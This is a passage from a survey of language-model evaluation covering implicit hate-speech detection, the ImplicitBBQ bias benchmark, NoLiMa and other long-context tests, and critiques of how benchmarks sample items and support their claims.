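| NV-Embed (7 billion) | 81.2 | 77.0 | 72.6 | 84.8 |
| NV-Embed, trained on each dataset | 81.2 | 87.0 | 90.4 | 86.7 |

NV-Embed and LAHN score less than a point apart on the corpus they were trained on, but NV-Embed leads by 20.35 points on ToxiGen, so an in-domain test alone would have shown almost none of this difference.

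When trained on tweets, NV-Embed scores within 2 points of its ToxiGen score when trained on ToxiGen itself. Most of LAHN's loss on ToxiGen therefore came from a weakness in that model rather than from overly indirect statements or labels incompatible with the corpus's. ImpScore rates ToxiGen as fairly explicit, so NV-Embed's higher score may reflect better handling of blunt statements without swear words more than of real hints. On DynaHate, a gap of 18 points remains. Some of it may come from different definitions of hate, and some from posts written to fool a classifier.

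Qwen3-8B is slightly larger than NV-Embed but did much worse, so size alone doesn't explain the improvement. Cheremetiev and colleagues point to how embedding models learn, which is by moving the representations of similar texts closer together and those of texts that only look similar further apart. They found no mention of the hate-speech datasets in the embedding models' training details, but the models may still have seen them.

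Even the best model, the classifier built on NV-Embed, still relies partly on who the target is. When a sentence called a group stupid, the classifier put the probability of hate at 0.53 for white people, 0.69 for Jews and 0.41 for an unspecified "they".

### ImplicitBBQ

In hate-speech detection, a model has to notice a meaning that the writer left unstated. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a model draws unfair conclusions from indirect cues.

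ImplicitBBQ builds on BBQ, a set of questions about short stories with two people in them. In one BBQ story, an old man and a younger man discuss an event from years ago, and the question is which of them has trouble remembering things. The story doesn't reveal this, so the correct answer is "unknown". Other versions add enough information to settle the question. ImplicitBBQ replaces explicit descriptions of the two people with "Person A" and "Person B" and indicates their identity through a characteristic, for example that A has wrinkles and B has smooth skin. It covers age, gender, region, religion, caste and socioeconomic status, with about 8,000 items that include enough information to answer and as many that don't.

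The table shows results on the ambiguous items. A bias score of 0 means the answers don't lean towards the stereotype, and 1 means every answer follows it.

| Model | Accuracy, identity named | Accuracy, identity implied | Bias, named | Bias, implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open-weight models (average) | 87% | 27% | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 98% | 68% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% | 76% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
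| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 42% | 0.12 | 0.09 |

All eight open-weight models showed more bias when the identity was implied. The three closed models' bias scores stayed low, but their accuracy fell by 21 to 47 points, so indirect cues did affect them. GPT-5-mini named one of the two people in 58% of cases when it should have answered "unknown", though its choices followed the stereotype only slightly more often than not. (The closed models answered only a subset of 600 items.)

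The definition of the bias score helps explain the open-weight results. If s is the share of answers naming a person that fit the stereotype, then

bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2s − 1).

Putting the averages for the open-weight models into this formula gives an s of roughly 70% both when the identity is named and when it is implied. The figure is imprecise because it combines averages over models and types of identity. So when the identity was implied, the models answered "unknown" far less often, but their other answers were hardly more stereotyped.

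When Vedula and colleagues replaced the cues with irrelevant facts, such as that Person A has a blue pen, the open-weight models answered at least 93% of the ambiguous items correctly, so the unusual format didn't cause their errors with the indirect cues. When the story contained the answer, the models were right 93% to 98% of the time with indirect cues, about as often as when the identity was named.

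The open-weight models evidently recognized many of the indirect cues, since a model that missed the link between wrinkles and age would have had no basis for treating the two people differently. These results therefore don't fit a general claim that models fail on indirect language. The cues just didn't prompt the caution that words like "old" or "Muslim" do. Adding fairness instructions and five worked examples raised the models' average accuracy on the ambiguous items to 89% and reduced bias to 0.06, so they were able to avoid acting on the cues. A detector that overlooks a veiled threat would need a different remedy, because it has to infer more from the text.

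The average also combines widely varying results for different types of identity. When identity was implied, the open-weight models' mean bias was 0.60 for caste and 0.11 for religion.

### Disagreement among annotators

People often disagree about whether a post implies hate. Yin and Zubiaga describe an attempt to label tweets as implicit or explicit white supremacism. Agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.11, where 1 is perfect). Most disagreements were over whether a tweet was implicit or neutral, and the researchers dropped the distinction.

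For the Implicit Hate Corpus, all three crowd workers agreed on only 45.6% of tweets. As a simple model, suppose there were two labels and each worker independently chose the right one with probability q. All three agree with probability 1 − 3q(1 − q), which equals 45.6% when q is about 0.76. The majority is then wrong with probability

(1 − q)²(1 + 2q) ≈ 14%.

In this model, even a perfect detector would agree with only about 86% of the majority labels. If some tweets were harder to label than others, the labels would be even less accurate. The research assistants later removed some of the errors by rejecting 15% of the tweets that the crowd had labelled as implicit hate, so 86% isn't a strict limit. But Jasper, another of the embedding models, already reaches 85.0% accuracy on the corpus, so further gains may come mostly from imitating the annotators' mistakes better.

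Vedula and colleagues asked 110 people which group each of 140 characteristics suggested, and kept as cues only the 60 on which agreement was substantial. No cue for race passed, so the benchmark doesn't cover race. The remaining cues are fairly obvious, such as a beard for a man or homelessness for a poor person. Dropping the disputed cues makes the correct answers easier to defend, but it also removes vaguer hints, which are probably common in real text.

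## Long documents in which the question shares no words with the answer

The implied complaints and coded posts in the earlier tests were mostly a sentence or two long. In a contract, a case file or a novel, a model has to find the relevant sentence before it can work out what the sentence implies. The difficulty depends on the context length, the amount of text the model receives at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). It also depends on whether the wording of the question helps the model find that sentence.

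### The needle-in-a-haystack test

In 2023 Greg Kamradt published a test that became a standard check on whether models can use long texts. The tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long irrelevant text, the haystack, and asks a question that only the needle answers. Repeating the test with different haystack lengths and needle positions shows where a model starts to miss the needle.

Leading models now score close to 100%, partly because the question usually repeats the needle's words. If the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is "Who lives next to the Semper Opera House?", a word processor's search function would find the sentence. Language models can do something similar because their attention mechanism, which weighs earlier tokens when the model produces the next one, is good at picking up repeated patterns.

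In *NoLiMa*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) measured roughly what share of a question's words also appear in the text that answers it. The share was 91% for the original needle test, 81% for the question-answering part of RULER, a harder successor, and 97% for ∞Bench, which asks about very long documents. The ∞Bench figure compares the question with the whole document, and a document that long contains most everyday words somewhere, so the figure doesn't show that the sentence with the answer repeats the question.

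### How NoLiMa works

NoLiMa keeps the needle-in-a-haystack test but removes the words that the question and the needle share, which reduces word overlap to 7%. Each test item is built in five steps.

1. **Write the needle.** One needle reads "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House." The program picks the name at random from names that do not occur in the haystack.
2. **Write the question.** "Which character has been to Dresden?" requires the model to know that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder, two-hop version asks about the state of Saxony, so the model also has to know that Dresden is in Saxony. Other needles concern diet, such as a vegan who cannot eat fish-based meals.
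3. **Build the haystack.** A program joins random snippets of under 250 tokens from ten openly licensed books.
4. **Clean it.** The researchers delete sentences with words that closely resemble the question's keyword. A language model then searches the text in short pieces for anything else that could pass as an answer, and a researcher decides what to remove.
5. **Plant the needle.** It goes into 26 evenly spaced positions in turn. With 58 pairs of needle and question and five haystacks, this makes 58 × 5 × 26 = 7,540 tests at each length.

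Modarressi and colleagues check that the questions are easy in themselves by calculating a base score from each question's best result across texts of 250, 500 and 1,000 tokens. A model's effective length is the longest text on which it keeps at least 85% of its base score.

The main comparison covers 13 models that supposedly handle at least 128,000 tokens. The table shows five of them and GPT-4.1, which the researchers tested later.

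| Model | Base score | 1,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.1% | 89.2% | 69.7% | 8,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3% | 94.2% | 72.1% | 42.7% | 2,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6% | 86.4% | 63.9% | 48.2% | 2,000 |
| Command R+ | 90.9% | 77.0% | 39.5% | 7.4% | under 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 85.4% | 61.7% | 29.8% | 4,000 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0% | 95.6% | 87.5% | 79.8% | 16,000 |

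At 32,000 tokens, all of the 13 models except GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored less than half of their base score. GPT-4.1 did better, but its score still fell to 64.7% at 128,000 tokens, about an eighth of the length it accepts.

Taking the best of three results makes the base score a little high. Command R+ is already 14 points below its base score at 1,000 tokens, so not all of its decline comes from long text. GPT-4o is only about a point below its base score at that length.

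### Length and indirectness together

Modarressi and colleagues also tested two kinds of question that share words with the document. A direct question names the opera house. A multiple-choice question still asks about Dresden but offers four names, including Yuki, so the model can search the document for them. The results for Llama 3.3 70B follow.

| Question | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
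| Direct | 98.3% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| One-hop (Dresden) | 84.1% | 73.2% | 56.2% |
| One-hop, four names offered | 98.7% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| Two-hop (Saxony) | 57.4% | 42.7% | 25.9% |
| Two-hop, four names offered | 96.3% | 94.6% | 87.2% |

The model's score drops sharply only when the text is long and the question is indirect. At 1,000 tokens, it scores 97.1% on indirect questions that take one hop and 90.6% on those that take two. At 32,000 tokens, it scores 98.5% on direct questions, but 42 points less on one-hop indirect questions and 73 points less on two-hop ones.

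The kinds g in the weighting identity have to combine length and indirectness. A tester might have one benchmark of long texts with direct questions and another of short texts with indirect questions. Llama 3.3 70B would do well on both, but no reweighting of the two could predict its score of 26% on long texts with indirect questions, because neither benchmark contains such texts.

Guessing explains little of the improvement in the multiple-choice format. A random guess among four names is right 25% of the time, so a score of 87.2% corresponds to knowing the answer in (87.2 − 25) / 75 = 83% of cases, still far above 25.9%.

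Reasoning before answering raised Llama's two-hop score at 32,000 tokens from 25.9% to 34.3%, but the score remained low. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 fell from a base score of 99.9% to 31.1% on the ten hardest pairs.

The order of two models can also depend on whether the words match. Zhang, Ping and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs*, ran small open models on NoLiMa and on one of RULER's needle tests. Qwen3-4B beat Qwen2.5-7B by 99.6% to 94.3% on the RULER test but lost to it by 16.1% to 28.5% on NoLiMa. (The averages cover texts of up to 64,000 tokens for RULER and 32,000 for NoLiMa, so the RULER test was easier despite its longer texts.)

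Zhang and colleagues then changed how the models encode position, so that the sentences that already received the most attention were treated as closer to the question. They did not delete any text or retrain the models. Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score rose from 28.5% to 46.1%, while its scores on RULER's ordinary questions rose by a point or less. Many of the failures on NoLiMa therefore probably occur because the model does not find the sentence containing the answer.

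### Longer inputs with the evidence held fixed

A model could also find the evidence and still fail to use it. Du, Tian and colleagues tried to isolate this failure in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025). They took short problems, put the evidence at the start and the question at the end, and filled the space between with essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham. The problems were school mathematics (GSM8K), exam questions (MMLU), small programming tasks (HumanEval) and sums of three variables from a list of 50. In a separate run, they asked two open models to recite the evidence and the question, and counted a single wrong character as a failure.

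The clearest result is for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. With 30,000 tokens of input, the model recited 97% of the problems exactly, the same share as with no filler, but its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the model's margin above chance fell from 38 points to 14.

Recitation was less reliable in other cases, although the paper's title refers to "perfect retrieval". At 30,000 tokens, exact recitation fell by 17 points for Llama on the variable sums and by 29 points for Mistral 7B on MMLU. But Llama's accuracy on the sums fell by 85 points, so failed recitation can explain only a small part of that loss.

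Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank spaces. In another version, they masked the filler so the model could not attend to it and only the distance between evidence and question changed. Finally, they moved the blanks in front of the evidence, which removed the distance but kept the length. The table gives Llama's losses in percentage points with 30,000 tokens.

| Task | Score without filler | Essays between | Blanks between | Masked filler between | Blanks before the evidence |
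|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable sums | 96% | 85 | 48 | 50 | 20 |
| GSM8K | 88% | 12 | 7 | 20 | 7 |
| MMLU | 63% | 24 | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| HumanEval | 57% | 48 | 32 | 50 | 18 |

Distance explains much of the loss on the sums and the programming tasks, because putting the evidence next to the question reduces it considerably. On MMLU the arrangement hardly matters. Some loss remains in every task even when the blanks come first, which supports the claim that length alone can hurt. Modarressi and colleagues found similar evidence in NoLiMa with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Its two-hop scores fell as they added text before the needle, even though they kept the needle within the last 2,000 tokens.

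However, some of the loss may come from how unusual an input of thirty thousand blanks is. The recitation check also shows only that the model can copy out the evidence when told to, not that it looks back at the evidence when told only to answer. Du and colleagues propose a remedy that would help in either case. The model first recites the relevant text, then answers from a new, short prompt that contains only the recitation. With 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 35.5% to 66.7%.

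The results for closed models are much weaker evidence, and part of the table that reports them is wrong. Claude's figures for the variable sums match its figures for HumanEval at all four lengths, which must be a copying error. Its MMLU score apparently falls by 67.6 points to 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its replies were probably refusals or in the wrong format. The version of Claude also differs between the table and the text.

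Leaving Claude aside, the closed models are GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. With 30,000 blanks, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on HumanEval, 1.0 on MMLU and none on the sums. Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9 points on MMLU and 1.8 on HumanEval, stayed at 100% on the sums and gained 6.2 on GSM8K. The evidence for a large effect of length alone therefore comes from two small open models, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, which were among the strongest models of 2024, showed little of it.

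### Retrieval or reading

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, October 2026) compares two ways of answering questions about a large collection of documents. One puts whole documents into the prompt. The other uses a search program to pick out the passages most similar to the question and gives the model only those. "Retrieval" in the title mainly means this search step. Du and colleagues, whom the title seems to contradict, use the word for a model's ability to locate text inside its own prompt.

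The main experiment uses 50 questions about news, each of which needs two to four facts from different articles. In one condition the model received every article it needed and 20 others, about 58,000 tokens in all. In the other, the search program chose ten passages from a collection of 609 articles.

| Model | Whole articles | Ten passages | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 60% | 76% |
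| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 48% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 44% | 66% |

The top ten passages contained at least one needed fact for 82% of the full set of 2,255 questions, but every needed fact for only 19%. With 200 passages, the search found every needed fact for 90% of the 50 questions. The facts it missed for the other 10% could account for most of the remaining gap, so the results fit the title.

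Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours whole articles, because the model always received the right ones while the search program had to find them among 609. They also ran a fairer test, in which both methods drew on the same 11 research papers. All five models still scored higher with whole papers, by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, though on only 38 answerable questions.

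Du and colleagues keep the evidence fixed and vary the length, while Banerjee and colleagues vary how the evidence reaches the model. Banerjee and colleagues' tests on real documents have no version with only the needed paragraphs, so they can't measure how much the extra length hurts performance. A search step can hurt performance more than long prompts do, even if long prompts also hurt it.

The practical advice does differ, because one study favours shortening the prompt and the other favours whole documents. Suppose that a model scores a_long on the whole text and a_short on the evidence alone, that the selection step keeps all the evidence with probability c, and that the model is always wrong when some is missing. Shortening then pays if c × a_short > a_long, or

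c > a_long / a_short.

For Mistral on GSM8K with 26,250 tokens of essays, the threshold is 35.5 / 70.6, or about 50%. For GPT-4o with 30,000 blanks, it is 80.8 / 87.8, or 92%. A search that keeps all the evidence 19% of the time would meet neither threshold, but a model that recites a single block of text almost perfectly would exceed both. These numbers come from different tasks, so they only illustrate why a stronger reader needs a much better search step to benefit from a shorter prompt.

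Search programs also perform worse when the question and the answer share no words. In an adapted version of NoLiMa with a million characters of text, a similarity search had to return 96 of about 5,700 lines to be sure of including the line with the answer for one-hop questions, and 890 lines for two-hop questions. When an 8-billion-parameter model re-ranked the lines by relevance, it put the right line first for every one-hop question in the book tested. Judging short pieces of text against the question avoided the difficulty that long texts create.

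Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, report large losses at far shorter lengths. For each of 200 questions, they took a window of up to 256 tokens around the answer and added unrelated passages until the text reached 2,048 tokens. GPT-4.1's score fell from 63.5% to 57.0% on SQuAD, where the answer is in a single passage, and from 57.5% to 30.5% on HotpotQA, where answering requires combining several passages. The loss on HotpotQA is about four times as large, although Dhara and Sheth describe it as "nearly twice" in their abstract.

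Missing passages, rather than length, are probably the main reason for the HotpotQA result. A window of text around the answer can leave out other passages that the question depends on. With only 256 tokens to read, a model can still pick a likely name from the one passage it has. When that passage sits among seven times as much unrelated text, the model may have no way to tell which passage the question is about. GPT-4.1 scored 95.2% on NoLiMa with 2,000 tokens, which supports this explanation. Repeating the experiment with all of HotpotQA's supporting passages would show whether the explanation is correct.

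Dhara and Sheth suggest that a model's attention to the evidence shrinks in proportion to s/L, the evidence's share of the text, and that success on a question with k pieces of evidence shrinks as (s/L)^k. Lengthening the text from 256 to 2,048 tokens would then cut success on SQuAD to an eighth of its original level. Success fell by only a tenth, so attention must be far more selective than their formula implies.

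### Newer models and real documents

Banerjee and colleagues also ran newer models on their adapted version of NoLiMa. The table shows how many of 16 two-hop questions each model answered correctly when asked only for the answer. A million characters is about 240,000 tokens.

| Model | 10,000 characters | 200,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 13 | 11 | 13 |
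| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 | 8 | 6 | too long |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 14 | too long |

GPT-4o's results show that this version of NoLiMa is easier than the original, so GPT-5's results on it don't show that GPT-5 has solved NoLiMa. GPT-4o answered 14 of 16 questions (88%) correctly at 200,000 characters, or about 48,000 tokens, but scored only 57.4% on the original two-hop questions at 32,000 tokens. The adapted version keeps only the needles about diet and tests four positions instead of 26. A score of 15 out of 16 is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from 72% to 99%.

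The prompt also affects scores. Asking for the line numbers of the evidence along with the answer raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 13 to 15 at a million characters, but lowered GPT-4o's from 14 to 7 at 200,000.

Matching words still helped at least one of the newer models a great deal. Banerjee and colleagues built another test from a long list of invented facts. One question is "Which smart wearable was launched by a company based in Mumbai?", and the two facts needed to answer it contain the words "launched", "smart wearable" and "based in Mumbai". Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 93% to 100% on this test at up to 700,000 characters, but answered only half of the two-hop NoLiMa questions at that length. Testing with only the invented facts would have missed this weakness, although the filler also differs between the tests, so wording may not be the only reason for it.

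On the real research papers, scores were well short of perfect even with the right paper in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 earned 0.70, GPT-5.5 0.67 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 on the 38 answerable questions, with GPT-5 as the judge. These figures are rough. GPT-5 itself scored 0.61 on this sample and 0.76 on a larger one with 150 answerable questions. (The study gives the typical length of the 11 papers together as 32,000 characters, which would be under 3,000 per paper, so it probably means tokens.)

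The models often answered correctly without citing all the required evidence. GPT-5 answered 86% of the news questions correctly, but it both answered correctly and cited every required line for only 28% of them. Sonnet 4.5 answered 82% correctly and did both for only 8%. The models may have based some of their other correct answers on different lines that state the same fact, which the scoring would not accept.

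*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tests GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on artificial tasks of 128,000 tokens and on tasks of up to 365,000 tokens derived from LongBench, an earlier long-context benchmark. Several models did quite well until the researchers made the tasks harder, and then all the models' scores collapsed. Length alone therefore caused these models no great difficulty, which agrees with the small losses that Du and colleagues found for GPT-4o. None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026.

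Using documents at their natural length makes it hard to separate the effect of length from the difficulty of the text. Wang, Min and Zou (2026), in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, gave Qwen2.5-7B short encyclopedia passages and long narratives without cutting or padding them. The model's score stayed around 0.56 up to about 51,000 tokens and was 0.30 by about 64,000. But the texts and questions differed at each length, so the longer ones may also have been harder. NoLiMa avoids this problem by asking the same questions at every length.

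### A planted sentence in joined book excerpts

NoLiMa can keep its questions constant only because its documents are artificial. These documents differ from real ones in ways that could make the test too hard or too easy.

Real documents repeat themselves. A novel in which Yuki lives beside the opera house would probably mention Dresden's streets, trams and neighbours on many pages. Suppose it contained five independent hints, and a model made use of each with probability 25.9%, Llama 3.3 70B's two-hop score at 32,000 tokens. The chance of using at least one would be

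1 − (1 − 0.259)⁵ ≈ 78%.

Hints in a real story overlap, so the true gain would be smaller. Still, the fact appears only once in a NoLiMa text, so the benchmark represents a single clause in a contract better than a theme in a novel.

Real documents also contain misleading passages, which Modarressi and colleagues deliberately removed from their test documents. When they added one irrelevant sentence containing the question's keyword, such as "There was an article about Dresden in the daily newspaper", GPT-4o's effective length dropped from 8,000 tokens to 1,000. *UNREAL* (2026) reports that filler that a search program picked for its similarity to the question lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same amount of random filler, and that the difference grew as the filler got longer. A lawyer's file on one dispute is full of passages about the same people and places, so it resembles the similar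 filler more than the random filler.

The effect of the joins is harder to predict. The needle would stand out in an unbroken chapter because it is unrelated to the text around it, and it opens with "Actually" to separate it from the previous sentence. But abrupt shifts are normal in a haystack that changes books about every 250 tokens, and a model can't use the plot to predict where a character's home is likely to come up. Planting the same needles in whole chapters would show how much the joins matter.

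A law firm estimating how often a model would fail on the firm's files would need to know how many of its lawyers' questions share few words with the passages that answer them. It could apply the same overlap measure to a sample of past questions, but it would have to compare each question with the passage that answers it, not with the whole file.

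## A review of 445 benchmarks and the wider criticism of their validity

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers to find out where the test items came from and how well the researchers supported their conclusions. Most benchmark builders take less care than a law firm would if it sampled its own lawyers' questions before trusting a benchmark.

The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" in the title or abstract left 2,189. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts accepted 445 of them. One expert per article then answered a fixed list of questions about what the benchmark measures, its task, its scoring and its claims.

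### Where test items come from

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Uses only constructed tasks | 28.5% |
| Includes items the researchers wrote by hand | 43.3% |
| Reuses data from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Includes items a language model generated | 31.2% |
| Selects at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| Reports uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
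| Offers evidence of its own validity | 53.4% |

A complete real-world task might be to turn someone's question into a working database query. In one constructed task, a model reads an invented conversation and answers questions about what each speaker believes.

A benchmark that reuses data also has that data's gaps. For example, AdvGLUE takes its sentiment items from SST-2, so they are all short sentences and include none that annotators labeled neutral.

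The paper gives two different figures for convenience sampling (choosing items because they are readily available). In the results section, 12.3% of benchmarks used only convenience sampling and "another 27.0%" used it in part, for a total of 39.3%. In the recommendations section, the figure is 27.0%, which is apparently meant as the total.

The paper's other percentages favour the higher total. The review distinguishes four sampling methods, and 47.6% of benchmarks used only one of them. If the other 52.4% used at least two each, the totals for the four methods must add up to at least

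47.6 + 2 × 52.4 = 152.4%.

The totals for the other three methods add up to 118.5%, which leaves at least 33.9% for convenience sampling. This minimum is uncertain because some articles may have fitted none of the four methods, or one of the other three figures may not be a total.

### The advice on representative datasets

Bean and colleagues use AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, to illustrate the problem. Its questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic manageable. A model's score on them therefore doesn't predict how it would do on similar questions with larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

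The review of 445 benchmarks recommends random or stratified sampling. However, a random sample of AIME problems would not help, because all of them use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. So the sampling has to start from a description of the target text rather than from an existing dataset.

In stratified sampling, the tester divides the target text into kinds and draws a set number of items from each. This suits robustness tests because the interesting kinds are often rare. Suppose that 5% of a company's emails imply a complaint without stating it, and that a model classifies 70% of those correctly. A random sample of 200 emails would include about ten such emails, and the standard error of the model's accuracy on them would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or 14 points. If the tester collects 100 such emails instead, the standard error falls to under 5 points. The tester then uses the weighting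 identity to restore the true shares when calculating an overall score.

The advice also covers items that probe known weaknesses, such as rewordings of the same question. Bean and colleagues apply their checklist to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They would add reworded questions but still call the benchmark generally valid for school mathematics. They have doubts about treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

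### How far to trust the percentages

Many of these judgements are subjective. Experts coded 46 of the articles twice, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from random answers and 1 is perfect agreement. For a question with two possible answers, this score means agreeing 76% of the time.

Errors of that size could distort the small percentages most. Two coders who each err independently on 14% of yes/no questions would agree about 76% of the time. At that error rate, coders would record a practice found in only 3% of articles as present in 16% of them. Small differences between the percentages mean little, even though the figure for statistical tests is probably more reliable than this, since it is easier to see whether a paper reports a test than to judge whether a task is realistic.

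According to the paper, 31.2% of articles compare their results with a more realistic setting, but the appendix shows that this figure includes 119 cases in which the expert already considered the benchmark realistic. Only 23 cases, about 5%, involved an actual comparison.

The keyword search excluded papers that call their data a "challenge set" or a "dataset". Restricting the review to conference papers excluded benchmarks that companies release without peer review. The review also excluded MR, SST-2, AG News, IMDB, SNLI and MNLI because they appeared before the period it covered for their conferences. The percentages therefore describe newer benchmarks than those used for most of the attack and out-of-domain results.

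Bean and colleagues did not rerun any benchmark with better-sampled items, so their review shows how common a practice is but not how much it changes a score. A convenience sample does not distort the score if accuracy is the same on the texts it leaves out. For example, models trained on SST-2 had nearly the same accuracy when tested on IMDB.

### General claims from particular datasets

The complaint about convenience is older than the review. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) compare benchmarks of general ability to the museum in a children's book about the Muppet Grover, which gave the paper its title. The museum supposedly contains everything, but its rooms follow no system and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. The paper argues that these benchmarks have the same flaw, because any dataset is finite and comes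 from a particular place, however much data is added.

Raji and colleagues' main example from language is GLUE. Its builders asked colleagues for suggestions, received about 30 and filtered them largely on practical grounds, such as licensing and whether models still had room to improve. Raji and colleagues call such collections "samples of convenience". They object that GLUE omits pragmatics, the study of what speakers mean beyond the literal meaning of their words, and therefore most of what makes an opinion implicit. They also say it lacks proper handling of negation. The criticism about negation is only partly fair, since GLUE includes double negation in its diagnostic set, which doesn't count towards the main score.

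People still treated success on these tests as a sign of much broader ability. In 2021 Microsoft described DeBERTa's result on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, as "an important milestone toward general AI". But on AdvGLUE, published the same year, DeBERTa scored about a third lower than on GLUE.

Saying that a model is robust can be the same kind of overstatement. A TextFooler test on MR supports a claim about how the model handles near-synonym substitutions in snippets of film reviews. Calling the model robust without naming the edits and the texts extends that result to untested cases.

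Raji and colleagues' position paper rests on two case studies, GLUE and the image collection ImageNet, and does not measure how often broad claims are wrong. Bean and colleagues' review provides some evidence against the charge, since its experts judged the claims consistent with the benchmark's own definition in 435 cases and inconsistent in only 18. However, the experts may have been lenient, and many of the definitions were contested. Much of Raji and colleagues' criticism also concerns what other people later do with a benchmark, which the review did not examine.

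They propose using benchmarks only for concrete, well-defined tasks and studying broader abilities by other means, such as test suites like CheckList, error analysis, and adversarial testing to map where a model fails.

### What Bowman and Dahl ask of a benchmark

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, prefer to repair the standard tests. Bowman had helped build SNLI, MultiNLI and GLUE, so he is partly criticizing his own work. The paper sets four requirements for benchmarks.

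- **Validity.** The data should cover the full range of language used in the domain and test every skill the task needs. It should also be free enough of accidental cues that a model can't approach human scores by using them.
- **Reliable labels.** Test items should have correct and unambiguous answers. Does "Ed ate a burrito" imply "Ed ate a sandwich"? Most Americans would say no, but some officials have said yes.
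- **Statistical power.** The test should be large or hard enough to detect any difference that matters.
- **No reward for bias.** A model shouldn't score higher because it relies on social stereotypes.

Labels matter especially in a robustness test, because a changed answer counts as a failure. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that 20% of the examples across several inference datasets are significantly ambiguous. If a small edit leads a reader to switch from one reasonable interpretation to another, a model that makes the same switch has not made an error.

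The power requirement becomes expensive as scores rise. Going from 80% to 81% removes 5% of a model's errors, and a few thousand test items can detect it. Going from 98% to 98.1% also removes 5% of the errors, but Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting it takes a hundred times as much data. This is probably too high. When two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ answer separate samples, the number of items needed is proportional to

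[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

which makes the increase about twelvefold. Even so, few datasets could grow that much. The problem isn't confined to old tests either. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that rated 29 as highly saturated, including 43% of those less than two years old.

Bowman and Dahl don't think that realistic data alone would solve the validity problem. Question-answering benchmarks can use real questions, but people ask a product only what they think it can handle. For tasks that can use any text, such as guessing a missing word, natural examples may test factual knowledge more than understanding. Items that experts write are biased instead towards phenomena that researchers already study.

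### The dispute over adversarial data collection

One popular response to saturation was to collect only items that a current model gets wrong. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced ANLI, argues that repeating this in rounds gives researchers "a moving target" instead of a static benchmark that soon saturates.

Bowman and Dahl object to selecting test items because one model fails them, since such failure is neither necessary nor sufficient for an item to be useful. This selection can exclude whole skills that the task requires because that model already has them. A new model can also score higher because it differs from that model, without being better.

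Suppose models A and B each get 900 of 1,000 items right and their errors are independent. A tester builds a benchmark from the 100 items that A got wrong. B gets about 90 of these right, so A scores 0% and B scores 90%, though they are equally accurate on the full set. About 90 of B's 100 errors were on items that the tester threw away. The same effect favoured gpt-3.5-turbo in its comparison with T5 on BOSS.

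In ANLI's defence, the best model in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's 2026 tests still got over a fifth of it wrong, and their noun-deletion tests suggest that it contains fewer accidental cues than MNLI. Bowman and Dahl accept that adversarial selection can remove trivial cues, but they object to reading the resulting score as a measure of overall ability. The example of A and B suggests that they are right to object. They would still allow occasional contests that compare how hard different systems are to fool.

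### Old concerns that get less attention

In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) ask whether researchers in the field are forgetting what was already known. They sorted 257 papers on evaluation, published from 1981 to 2024, under 22 concerns. They had two language models suggest the labels and a third settle disagreements, and they checked every paper themselves.

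Seven concerns have no papers from 2022 to 2024. They include dataset artifacts, such as NLI hypotheses that reveal the label, and two concerns about the choice and reliability of statistical tests. The share of papers on whether better scores bring practical benefits fell from 8.5% before 2022 to 2.5% afterwards, while the share on reproducibility rose from 1.7% to 15.0%.

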